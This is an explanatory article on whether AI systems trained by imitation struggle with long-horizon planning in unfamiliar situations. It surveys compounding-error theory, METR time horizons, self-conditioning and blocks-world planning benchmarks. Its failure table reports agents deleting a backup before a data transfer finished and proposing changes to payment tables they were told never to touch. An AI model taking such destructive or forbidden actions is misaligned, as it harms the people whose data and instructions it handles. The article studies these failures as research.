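# Imitation and long-horizon planning in AI: does planning in unfamiliar situations resist scaling?

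## What does it mean to say that imitation is easy and planning is hard?

A common view in artificial intelligence (AI) research is that machines can fairly easily learn to reproduce behaviour that people have already recorded, but that carrying out a long plan in a situation nobody has recorded is much harder. Many who hold this view add that the difficulty may persist however far developers scale up the present kinds of systems. A small firm might, for example, give an AI system two jobs. The first is to write a standard office lease. Lawyers have written a great many of these, and a good new one has much the same clauses in much the same order. The second is to run a new business for a year in which a supplier goes bankrupt in March, a competitor halves its prices in June and the best salesperson leaves in September. Many books give general advice on running a business, but none describes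 this combination of events in this particular business, and a decision that looks sound in March may turn out badly in the autumn.

The lease draws on a known strength of language models. *Mean Articulation Machines*, an article on language models and business strategy, describes the models as amazing at articulating the "center of gravity" of a field that their training data cover. It also treats strategy as a range of increasingly difficult skills and says the models can handle a good part of that range, so the contrast is one of degree.

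As of December 2026, the leading AI systems use software tools on their own, often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and have solved famous mathematics problems that had long been open. People still disagree about how well these systems do at open-ended work where results come slowly or are hard to judge, such as the year in business.

### How developers make a language model

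The systems discussed here are mostly large language models, which are neural networks that take in and produce text. Their behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers make these models in stages.

Pretraining comes first and uses the most text. Developers gather a very large body of mostly human writing, split it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and train the network to predict the next one. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, gives an example in *Jagged Intelligence*, an essay for The Yale Review: "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he…" The network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. "Deserved" and "expected" should get high probabilities, and "grapes" and "apocalypse" very low ones. Suppose the original text continues with "deserved", and the network gave that word a probability of 0.2. The usual penalty is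 the negative logarithm of that probability, which is about 1.6 here and would be about 1.2 at a probability of 0.3. A training program works out how much each weight contributed to the penalty and adjusts all the weights slightly so that "deserved" would get a slightly higher probability next time. Pretraining repeats this process a vast number of times across the text.

The resulting model can continue almost any text, which is different from answering a question or following an instruction. So developers next fine-tune it on demonstrations, which are good responses that people write to sample requests. This is imitation learning, or training a system to reproduce the actions a demonstrator took in recorded situations. Its simplest form, behaviour cloning, treats each pair of situation and action as an example to copy. Pretraining works in nearly the same way, with the text so far as the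 situation and the next token as the action, which is why people describe language models as imitators.

Reinforcement learning (RL), by contrast, trains a system on its own attempts and makes rewarded actions more likely. In the version Mitchell describes, workers compare several responses from the model, and developers use those preferences to train it further. In RL with verifiable rewards, a program checks whether an attempt succeeded, for instance by running a test suite or comparing the result with a known answer. The model can attempt a problem thousands of times without anyone having to show it a solution. Current models therefore do more than imitate, and much of the dispute is about how much more they do.

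A deployed model usually runs inside a scaffold, the software that gives it tools, memory files and repeated turns. Its weights normally stay fixed, so whatever it worked out last week is lost unless the scaffold stored it. Such a model lacks what researchers call continual learning, the ability to improve lastingly from experience gained during deployment.

A task's horizon is the number of dependent steps, or the time, between its start and its result. (METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, uses "time horizon" more narrowly, to mean how long people take to complete tasks that a model finishes with a stated probability, usually 50%.) Planning means choosing actions by working out their later consequences and comparing alternatives. A shopkeeper who orders umbrellas every September because the previous owner did is not planning in this sense, even if the habit looks far-sighted.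 Distribution shift is a difference between the situations in a system's training and those it meets in use, as when a legislature rewrites the law on leases after the training data end.

### Three claims that usually travel together

The hypothesis bundles together claims that need different evidence.

The length claim is that success falls steeply as tasks get longer. A fair test would keep the material equally familiar and vary only the number of steps. Some decline would prove nothing, since people also make more mistakes on longer tasks. To be informative, the claim must be that the system's success falls faster than a competent person's would. Success rates that stayed nearly flat as equally familiar tasks got longer would be evidence against it.

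The novelty claim is that success falls steeply when the training data contained no similar case. A test of this claim keeps length fixed. Mitchell reports what amounts to a natural experiment, in which GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, did exceptionally well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones. If performance did not drop on new problems, that would count against the claim, provided the problems really were new, which is harder to establish than it sounds. François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) distinguishes situations that a system has not met from situations that neither the system nor its developer has met. A program that copes with a situation its developer foresaw may owe its success to the developer.

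The scaling claim is that more data, computing power and training of the current kinds will not remove these weaknesses. One failure by one model can't establish this, because the claim is about a trend. If it is true, improvement on these weaknesses should level off as models are scaled up. A failure that keeps shrinking from one generation of models to the next is evidence against it.

People can disagree about which training methods "of the current kinds" includes. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, a 2024 forum post, asked separately whether models lack general reasoning, whether scaling would fix that, and whether scaffolds could get around it. Its strongest evidence against scaling was that even the biggest models failed at puzzles about rearranging blocks once researchers disguised the wording. According to a note added a few months later, OpenAI's o1-preview did much better on the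 same puzzles, which was reason to shift significantly towards thinking that language models can reason generally. But OpenAI had trained o1-preview with a lot of reinforcement learning. Readers who agree on all these facts may still disagree about the scaling claim, because some count that training as scaling and others as a new method. As of December 2026, the current kinds of training include reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, so the claim has to cover models trained that way.

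These claims can be tested separately, because some tasks are long but familiar and others are short but new. Converting a large archive of invoices from one format to another takes thousands of steps, nearly all of which resemble something in the training data. A board game invented this morning may last only four moves, but no record of it exists. A system that handled the invoices well and played the game badly would be evidence for the novelty claim and against the length claim. The year in business is both long and unfamiliar, and its feedback is slow, so failure there would not show which difficulty caused it. Length can also create novelty, because small errors may accumulate until the system is in a situation that its training never covered.

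### Why people came to believe it

The suspicion is much older than neural networks. Chollet quotes Descartes, who wrote in 1637 that machines might do some things better than people but would "inevitably fail in others". He also quotes the computer scientist Friedberg, who wrote in 1958 that people must either turn activities such as directing an organisation into an exact science or leave them to a machine that needs no precise instructions.

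The earliest clear statement about modern neural networks appears to be Chollet's own. In *The limitations of deep learning*, a May 2017 post on the Keras software library's blog, he wrote that programming, scientific reasoning and long-term planning were out of reach for such networks "no matter how much data you throw at them". He argued that a network of this type is a chain of smooth geometric transformations from inputs to outputs, and that it learns a reliable mapping only where training examples lie close together. In his example, a network would need thousands or millions of trial launches to learn to land a rocket on the moon, while people use physics and succeed in a few. He called the network's ability local generalization and the human one extreme generalization. His argument combines the novelty claim with the scaling claim, and long-term planning is one of its leading examples.

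Chollet also claimed that nobody could train a network to read a product description and produce the program, even with millions of descriptions paired with the engineers' code. Models now do this routinely, so the strong form of the argument was wrong, though it remains an open question how far from its examples a network can go. Mitchell quotes a similarly confident 2022 essay in which Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and the philosopher Jacob Browning wrote that no amount of training on text alone would bring a system close to human intelligence, even if the training went on "until the heat death of the universe".

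One reason for the belief is that training text records results more fully than the deliberation behind them. A company's annual report, for example, might announce a new factory without mentioning the sites that the board rejected. A system trained on such records learns what people chose but seldom how they compared the options. Some text does include this reasoning, such as proofs, debugging discussions and candid memoirs, and developers can pay experts to write out theirs.

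Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, makes a second argument, based on animals, in *When Will AIs Develop Long-Term Planning?* (2023). By long-term planning he means pursuing goals that take a long time and require some prediction of the effects of several successive actions. Few species seem to do anything that needs planning more than a few days ahead. Beavers build dams and squirrels store food, but these appear to be instincts that the animals can't adapt to new purposes. Human success suggests that a general planning ability is useful, so evolution probably selected for it to some extent. Since it still took a very long time to appear, McCluskey infers that it is relatively hard to produce. He suspects that the bottleneck is causal knowledge, which children gain by interfering with the world and seeing what happens, whereas AI training in 2023 consisted almost entirely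 of finding correlations in a fixed dataset. He expected language models of roughly human level to remain comparatively weak planners, and guessed that AI at the time planned like a two-year-old but reasoned in other ways more like a four-year-old.

The facts about animals mostly hold up. *Wild Orangutan Males Plan and Communicate Their Travel Direction* (van Schaik, Damerius and Isler, 2013) analysed 1,169 loud calls by 15 male orangutans in Sumatra. The direction a male faced when calling near his nest in the evening predicted his direction of travel better than chance until late the next afternoon. The paper also notes that captive bonobos and orangutans have stored tools for use up to 14 hours later. These results are impressive, but they cover only about a day. *Testing two competing hypotheses for Eurasian jays' caching for the future* points out that some birds of the crow family live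 through a harsh season on food they hid the season before, but the study was testing whether hiding food involves planning. According to the 2024 review *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?*, researchers disagree about how to interpret such experiments, and some results have failed to replicate.

The rarity of planning is weaker evidence that it is hard. Van Schaik and colleagues give two other explanations for why planning is rare: large brains use a lot of energy, and innate rules often work nearly as well as planning. An ability can be rare because few animals would benefit from it.

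An argument from evolution points the opposite way. The roboticist Hans Moravec suggested in 1988 that perception and movement are hard for machines because a billion years of evolution refined those skills, while abstract thought is recent and only seems difficult. *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) develops the idea. The human genome holds around 400 megabytes and the brain something like 100 terabytes, so evolution cannot have specified each of the brain's connections. It could only shape the general design and the learning method, and it had time to do that well only for old skills that mattered a great deal for survival. Erdil therefore expected research, software engineering and substantial parts of high-level management to be automated before plumbing, but cautioned that data for management would be severely scarce.

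McCluskey and Erdil can both be right, because they measure different things. The time evolution took to produce planning is evidence of how hard it is to get started, while the short time since then is evidence of how good humans are at it, and so of how well a machine must plan to match them. AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* rejects this style of forecasting. It argues that the paradox has never been tested empirically, and seems true because AI researchers ignore the many tasks that are easy for both people and machines, or hard for both. Evolution seems to be weak evidence for either side.

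Chollet's 2019 paper supplied a better argument. It separates skill at a task from the efficiency with which a system acquires skill, and identifies intelligence with the efficiency, measured over a range of tasks and allowing for built-in knowledge, amount of practice and the difficulty of the generalization. A person who plays chess well must have learned it, so chess skill is a sign of a general ability to learn. A chess program's skill is no such sign, since with unlimited data or built-in knowledge its developers can "buy" as much skill as they like. Chollet also gives a formula for how far a task demands going beyond one's practice:

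GD = H(S | T) / H(S)

T is the shortest program that does as well as possible on the training situations, and S is the shortest program that does well enough on the test situations. H(S) is the length of the shortest description of S, and H(S | T) is the length of the shortest program that produces S given T. The ratio H(S | T)/H(S) is close to 0 if T already does well enough on the test situations, and close to 1 if T is no help. No general method exists for computing H, so the formula is more useful for clarifying an idea than for measuring anything, but the ratio would presumably be low for the lease and high for the year of surprises.

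*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about this definition, grants that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that it captures everything we intuitively mean by the word. The hypothesis doesn't depend on the definition, just on the observation that developers can train a system to be skilled at a task only where data or a checkable reward exists. If one of these exists for almost everything people want done, inefficient learning may hardly matter in practice, but neither exists for a situation that is new to everyone.

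### The case for starting from the other end

All of this assumes that learning to predict human text yields something no better than the humans who wrote it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, disputed this in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023). A web page might list large numbers, each followed by the two primes that multiply to give it. Whoever made the list only had to pick primes and multiply them, but a system that predicts the primes from the product must factor it, which is far harder. Much other writing is also harder to predict than to produce, though to a lesser degree, because the author had seen the event or thought for a week, while the predictor has only the words so far.

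Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in a 2023 interview with Dwarkesh Patel that predicting the next token well means understanding the reality that produced it. He suggested that a good enough network, asked what a person of great wisdom and ability would do, might extrapolate the answer from data about ordinary people, even if no such person exists. On this view, the gaps in the written record matter less, because predicting the board's decision well enough requires reconstructing some of the board's reasons.

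The argument establishes that the training task has no ceiling at human ability, but not that training gets a network anywhere near that level. Mitchell reports that by late 2025 Sutskever himself was saying that these models "generalize dramatically worse than people". Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who largely agreed with Yudkowsky, distinguished two possibilities in a reply to the 2023 post. A model's most useful reasoning might be the work it does to predict what a human would say, or it might be the human reasoning that it predicts. In the second case, its abilities would stay tied to the kinds of reasoning that people write down.

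Krishnan, in *Epicycles All The Way Down*, doubts that learning to predict text recovers the process that produced it, because many different programs can produce the same text. Krishnan appeals to a result in learning theory, Gold's theorem, which shows that for a rich enough class of programs, a learner that sees only positive examples is not guaranteed to settle on the program that produced them. Networks favour some solutions over others, and sufficiently varied text may rule out most of the wrong ones, but Krishnan leaves open how varied it would have to be. Two programs could match every lease and business memoir in the training data equally well and still make different decisions when the supplier goes bankrupt.

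## Why would a system trained to imitate fail more as a task gets longer?

Researchers found one answer while studying robots and video games, well before large language models existed. A system that copies a demonstrator learns only from situations the demonstrator encountered. After a mistake, it may end up in a situation the demonstrator never encountered, where it has no example to copy and is more likely to make another mistake.

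### One mistake leads to another

Suppose a network learns to steer from recordings of a driver who stays near the middle of the road. It copies the driver well until it takes a bend slightly late and drifts towards the verge. The recordings contain no examples of steering back from the verge, because the driver never needed to.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much this can cost. Let e be the error rate of the cloned policy (the learned rule for choosing actions) in the demonstrator's situations, and let T be the number of steps. Assume the worst, which is that every step after the first mistake goes wrong too. The chance that the first mistake comes at any given step is at most about e. A first mistake at step 1 spoils T steps, one at step 2 spoils T − 1, and so on. The expected number of spoiled steps is therefore at most about

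e × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = e × T(T + 1)/2

If a mistake also spoils every step after it, the expected number of spoiled steps grows with the square of the task's length. With an error rate of one in a thousand, a 100-step task would have about 5 spoiled steps on average, compared with 0.1 if each mistake spoiled only its own step. A 200-step task would have about 20.

Some problems are this bad. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite one in which a system learns to predict the next item in a sequence from the correct previous item, then has to run on its own outputs. With the same error rate and length, their formula gives about 4.7 mistakes. Pretraining has a similar structure, since a model learns to continue human text but in use has to continue its own. On other tasks the loss stays much closer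 to eT, because a mistake does no lasting harm.

The same paper introduced a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. The learner first trains on the demonstrator's runs, then attempts the task itself. The demonstrator supplies the right action for each situation the learner reached, the learner trains again on all the data collected so far, and the cycle repeats. In the driving example, the driver would have to show how to steer back from the verge, so the next version of the network could imitate that.

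With DAgger, the extra loss is on the order of u × e × T, where e is the learner's error rate in the situations its own actions lead to, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total loss if the demonstrator takes over straight afterwards. If the driver can get back into the lane within a few steps, u is small and the loss grows only in proportion to T. If the wrong action sends the car off a cliff, u can be as large as T and the guarantee is no better than before. DAgger beat earlier methods at steering in a racing game and at playing Super Mario Bros., but it needs a demonstrator who can answer questions. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the text on the web what they would have written after each of a model's mistakes. Developers can, however, pay people to correct samples, or use reinforcement learning to train a model on its own attempts.

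More recently, Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that the T² result is often too pessimistic even for plain cloning. The older calculation holds e fixed as the task gets longer. But longer demonstrations also contain more decisions to learn from, so e may fall. Foster and colleagues analysed cloning with the logarithmic penalty, which is also the usual penalty in pretraining. With n demonstrations, they found a loss of at most the order of

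T × log|Π| / n

where |Π| is the number of policies the learner chooses between. The standard result had T² in place of T. If the total payoff for a run stays within a fixed range however long the run is, T drops out altogether. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks did not increase the loss. Results for text generation were similar but less clear-cut.

These results hold only if the learner uses the same parameters at every step and can represent the demonstrator's policy, and if the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation. Language models do use the same weights for every token, but two people given the same opening paragraph will continue it differently. Foster and colleagues proved that T² growth can return when demonstrators vary, unless mistakes are easy to recover from. Imitation therefore risks compounding errors but does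 not always produce them.

### LeCun's sum and the chance of repair

Yann LeCun gave a simpler version of the argument for language models in 2023. These models are autoregressive, meaning that they produce one token at a time and predict each one from the text so far, including their own earlier tokens. If e is now the probability that a token takes the text outside the set of correct answers, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n. If each step has a 99% chance of going right, a 100-step task succeeds about 37% of the time and a 500-step task less than 1% of the time. In posts reproduced on the Japanese page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, LeCun wrote that training could reduce e but not eliminate the problem, and that solving it would require models that are not autoregressive.

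The sum is valid, as *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026) points out, but it assumes that e is the same throughout, that errors are independent and that nothing can undo an error. The argument rests mainly on the assumption that errors are permanent. Suppose instead that the model notices and repairs a share r of its errors before they do lasting damage. The fatal error rate per step is then e(1 − r), and the success rate is (1 − e(1 − r))^n. With e at 1%, the results are:

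| Share of errors repaired | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.004% |
| 50% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 90% | 90% | 37% |
| 99% | 99% | 90% |

The decline is still exponential. Repairing 90% of errors only makes a 1,000-step task as hard as a 100-step task was without repair.

Reliable checks along the way can help much more. Suppose a program checks the work every ten steps and the model gets up to three tries at each stretch. A stretch succeeds on the first try about 90% of the time and within three tries 99.9% of the time, so a 1,000-step task succeeds about 92% of the time. Without repair or checks, the chance is about one in 23,000. Programmers often have a test suite that provides this kind of check, but the owner of the small firm has nothing similar for the decisions made in March.

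Dropping the assumption that errors are independent also raises the predicted success rate, though by less. If half of all tasks carry no risk and the other half carry a 2% risk of error per step, the average risk per step is still 1%, but 57% of 100-step tasks succeed instead of 37%. *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) reports that LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview with Lex Fridman. Fridman asked whether the process might instead correct itself.

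The same calculation can even support the case for scaling. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, point out that if a model gets each step right with probability p and never corrects itself, it has an even chance of completing a task of ln 0.5 / ln p steps. Raising p from 99% to 99.9% looks like a tiny gain on a single-step test, but it lengthens that task from 69 steps to 693. The formula alone doesn't determine whether scaling will help, because that depends on how far e keeps falling and how many errors models learn to repair.

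### Do AI agents have a half-life?

The same arithmetic may describe AI agents, which are models that act through a scaffold. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, reanalysed METR's results on 170 tasks, including software engineering, cybersecurity and machine learning. Ord proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task, much as a radioactive atom has a constant chance of decaying. If an agent succeeds half the time on tasks of length h, its success rate at length t is

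0.5^(t/h)

An agent that can do a day's work half the time can then do two days' work only a quarter of the time. Setting the success rate to 80% gives t = h × ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 0.322h, so the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's original study, had a 50% time horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. Ord's formula predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. Ord thought the difference was within the margin of error, and a single estimate is noisy. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives the same model a 50% horizon of 60 minutes, with a confidence interval from 32 to 106 minutes.

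But the gap also appears in other models. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) fitted curves to METR's data for the ten models with 50% horizons of at least 100 minutes on the newer set of tasks. For nine of them, the 80% horizon was at most a quarter of the 50% horizon. On the older tasks, Zhao's curves imply ratios of about 0.27 for o3 and 0.29 for GPT-5, which are closer to a third but still below it.

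One explanation is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest. If length alone determined the odds, all these tasks would have had fairly similar success rates. Mixing hard and easy tasks also widens the gap between the 80% and 50% horizons, because the hard tasks cause early failures while the easy ones keep the success rate up at longer lengths. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 20 minutes on half of all tasks and three hours on the other half. Its overall success rate is 80% at about 12.5 minutes and 50% at about 50 minutes, a ratio of a quarter, even though its failure rate on each task never changes.

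Hamilton (2026) explained the data differently, by letting the failure rate change during a task. The curve is

success = exp(−(t/λ)^k)

where λ sets the overall timescale. If k is 1, the failure rate is constant, and if k is below 1, the rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for people. Those values for the leading models put the 80% horizon at between 15% and 28% of the 50% horizon. Hamilton suggested that agents which get through the early part of a task are overcoming problems, and that people are better at this. Bigger models had lower failure rates overall, but k showed no clear relation to size.

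Ord found this convincing and withdrew the constant hazard rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026). If the finding is right, it gives some support to the scaling claim, because scaling made failures rarer without making agents recover more like people. But Hamilton warned that the data were limited and that METR's usual curve fitted about as well. The choice of curve matters a great deal for work that must be reliable. By Ord's account, Hamilton's curve predicts a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as METR's does.

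The overall failure rate can fall even when the rate within each task does not. In the mixed example above, most of the hard tasks fail early, so the longer successes come mainly from easy tasks and the overall rate appears to fall. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao proved that the usual horizon curves, however precisely METR measures them, are compatible with a constant or even rising failure rate within each task.

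Repeated runs of the same task can show how much of the variation comes from differences between tasks. Zhao's reanalysis of METR's repeated runs found no good evidence that failure rates fall during a task, and some evidence that they rise for several leading models. The reanalysis assumed that the opening steps of a long task are as hard as the same steps in a short one.

Zhao then tested that assumption and found that it can fail. The task was a chain of simple sums, in which each step multiplies the previous result by one number from a list and adds another. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, attempted 100 problems eight times each at two lengths. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the problem had 24 steps, but in only 573 of 800 when the same problem continued to 48. A follow-up experiment suggested that most of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in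 the prompt, rather than from giving more answers. On a second model, gpt-oss-20b, the difference was larger, and the longer lists accounted for about half of it. When Qwen3-8B restarted from the correct result at step 24, its error rate on the remaining steps returned to the level of a short task. These are small models on an artificial task, but the experiment partly supports the claim about length, since it shows that the same steps can be harder within a longer task.

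### When a model sees its own mistakes

Sinha and colleagues tested one possible cause, the record that builds up as a model works. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned whole numbers between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Because the researchers supplied both the knowledge and the plan, the model only had to carry out the steps. The steps were also equally familiar throughout, which is necessary for a fair test of the length claim.

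The main tests used Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion weights, which had to answer without writing out any working. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first step. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. Larger models lasted longer, with no sign of diminishing gains. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on, so a small constant error rate can't fully explain the failures.

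Accuracy could have fallen because the text the model was reading got longer or because that text contained more of the model's own errors. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues wrote artificial histories with a chosen share of wrong answers and measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was somewhat below its starting level even after a perfect history, so length did some harm by itself. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect they call self-conditioning. Models with more than 200 billion weights, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect after a correct history but still got worse when the history contained errors.

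Pretraining is a plausible reason. A page of sums with several wrong answers is more likely than a clean page to contain another, so a model that predicts text well will tend to continue the pattern. Unlike the network in the driving example, which fails because it has no example to copy, the model would be copying its own earlier mistakes.

Reasoning models, which developers train with reinforcement learning to write out their working before they answer, did not show the effect. At turn 100, the accuracy of the Qwen3 reasoning models stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained the models to produce correct answers rather than likely continuations. Or earlier answers may have had less influence because the history no longer included the working behind them. Deleting old turns also helped ordinary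 models, which fits that explanation. Telling models to recheck their earlier answers did not reliably help, partly because they made mistakes while checking.

Writing out the working also greatly increased how much models could do in a single turn. The researchers looked for the largest number of words each model could add up with at least 80% accuracy. Without working, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 managed no more than six. With it, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Grok 4 managed 384, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and GPT-5 managed 2,176. These results, all from 2025 models, rule out the general claim that language models can't carry out long procedures.

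Adding up numbers is very different from running a business. The addition task has one correct plan, and its scoring gives no credit for correcting a mistake later. To see whether self-conditioning also matters in more realistic work, Sinha and colleagues read records of failed runs from three agent benchmarks. They judged that something similar had happened in about 20% of failures on GAIA, which tests general assistants, 33% on WebShop, which simulates online shopping, and 48% on ALFWorld, which simulates household tasks. These are rough estimates, since it is often unclear which step in a run was wrong.

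### Where long agent runs break down

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, studied failures across a wider range of work, using more than 3,100 runs by versions of GPT-5 and Claude 4 on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. They lengthened tasks by adding necessary steps or joining several tasks together. Success rates usually fell slowly at first, then sharply. The sharp drop came after very few extensions on web tasks, and later on database and operating-system tasks.

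Part of this decline comes from multiplying probabilities and does not support the claim about length. An agent that completes each of three independent tasks 80% of the time will complete all three only 51% of the time.

The more distinctive part of the study is its account of why runs failed. A language model sorted the failures into seven categories, which the researchers put into two groups. Errors that arose during the run made up 72.5% of failures, and limitations in the agent's design made up 27.5%. The database tasks illustrate each category:

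| Category | Group | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | During the run | The agent keeps using old column names after the database has changed |
| Instruction | During the run | It applies a stock definition of "churned users" instead of the company's own |
| Planning error | During the run | It deletes the backup before it has finished moving the data |
| History error accumulation | During the run | It leaves deleted records in an early table, which inflates every later result |
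| Memory limitation | Design | It retrieves only part of the description of a large database |
| Catastrophic forgetting | Design | It proposes a change to the payments tables after an instruction never to touch them |
| False assumption | Design | It assumes that every table has a column for the creation date |

The sorting is reasonably consistent but not exact. On 40 failed runs, agreement between two human experts was 0.61, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement between the language model and one of the experts was 0.84. A single failure can also have several causes, as when an agent forgets an instruction and then makes a bad plan because of it.

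Wang and colleagues found that planning and memory failures became dominant as tasks got longer, and concluded that stronger base models alone are unlikely to fix them. Their evidence for that conclusion is weaker than their evidence for the failures, because the main comparison used two models released in 2025, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4. Comparing models of similar age doesn't test whether a weakness shrinks from one generation to the next.

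The planning failures also need a different explanation from the errors in the adding task, where the researchers supplied the plan. An agent that deletes a backup too early may have carried out the deletion perfectly, but it chose that step without considering what would happen if the transfer failed.

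## Do language models work out plans or recall them?

The agent that deleted a backup too early had not worked out what would follow. Researchers can't easily measure how often models work out the consequences of their actions, because in most real tasks nobody knows all of those consequences. They therefore use puzzles with complete rules, where a program can check every move.

### Planning as search

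Suppose three blocks, A, B and C, are on a table. C sits on A, and B stands by itself. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. A robot hand can hold one block at a time and can lift a block only if nothing is on top of it. The hand has four actions: picking up a block from the table, putting one down on the table, stacking one on another, and unstacking one from another.

The state is the current arrangement of the blocks, including any block in the hand. A plan is a sequence of permitted actions that leads from the first state to one that satisfies the goal. A planning program finds a plan by search, which means trying actions in a simulated copy of the puzzle before moving any real blocks.

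At the start, the hand can either pick up B or unstack C from A. Picking up B looks better because stacking it on C achieves half the goal in two actions, but A would then be at the bottom of the tower, where the hand couldn't reach it without taking the other two blocks off again. The program finds this problem by looking ahead, then backtracks to the earlier state to try the other action. If the hand first moves C to the table, it can then stack B on C and A on B. This plan takes six actions, compared with ten for stacking B on C first and then undoing it.

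Three blocks have only 22 possible states, so a program can check them all. Ten blocks can form almost 59 million arrangements, so planning programs estimate which states are closest to the goal and explore those first. One way to estimate the distance quickly is to assume that actions never undo anything. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) found in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* that this estimate accurately ranked puzzles by the length of their shortest solution, with an average correlation of 0.93 across three kinds of puzzle.

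A solver could also produce the six actions without any search. This puzzle is a textbook example, so a model may have seen the solution during pretraining. Or it may know the recipe of putting every block on the table and then building the tower from the bottom up. This recipe always works, and here it gives the same six actions. We can't tell from the answer alone whether the solver remembered it, followed a recipe or compared alternatives.

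### The same puzzle in disguise

Renaming everything in the puzzle makes recall harder. If "stack" becomes "overcome" and "unstack" becomes "feast", the rules and valid plans stay the same. A search program does just as well, because it uses only the rules, but a model that relies on familiar descriptions of blocks should do worse.

Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University built this comparison into PlanBench, a set of planning tests introduced in 2022. The ordinary version is called Blocksworld and the disguised one Mystery Blocksworld. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) later tested models on 600 problems with three to five blocks and solutions of 2 to 16 steps. GPT-4 solved about 35% of the ordinary problems but only one of the 600 disguised ones. LLaMA 3.1 405B, the best model of that generation on the ordinary problems, solved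 62.6% of them and 0.8% of the disguised ones.

A worked example raised GPT-4's score on the disguised problems to only 4.3%. When the prompt explained how to translate the new names back into the old ones, the score was still 10%. If GPT-4 had translated the names and then solved the ordinary puzzle, it should have scored close to 35%, so it was apparently not combining two things it could do separately. Valmeekam and colleagues described such models as approximate retrievers.

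OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, did far better. It solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones. The researchers also made a new disguise from random strings, in case the published one was in the model's training data, and o1-preview solved 37.3% of those problems. But it solved only 23.6% of ordinary problems with 6 to 20 blocks and solutions of at least 20 steps. It identified just 27% of impossible problems as impossible, and for 54% of them it gave a full plan that could not work.

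Newer models have done much better, on harder problems. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025, since updated with 2026 models) tested models on 45 newly generated problems for each of eight kinds of puzzle. Some problems had hundreds of blocks and needed more than a thousand steps. The models had no tools, and a program checked every plan. The comparison included Scorpion Maidu, a search program that won a section of the 2023 International Planning Competition and had 30 minutes per problem.

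| Solver | Solved with ordinary names (of 360) | Solved with random names (of 360) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |

DeepSeek-R1 solved about 41% fewer problems when they were disguised, GPT-5 about 26% fewer and Gemini 3.1 Pro about 6% fewer. Familiar wording still helps, but the best model in this comparison depends on it very little. However, Gemini 3.1 Pro had to write much more reasoning to solve the disguised problems, and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens.

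Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning showed that it regularly recognised four of the eight disguised puzzles from their structure, which might have allowed it to recall a known method. But the disguise reduced the number of solutions it found by seven across those four puzzles and by the same number across the four it never recognised, where it had solved more to begin with. Recognition therefore can't explain most of its success on the disguised puzzles.

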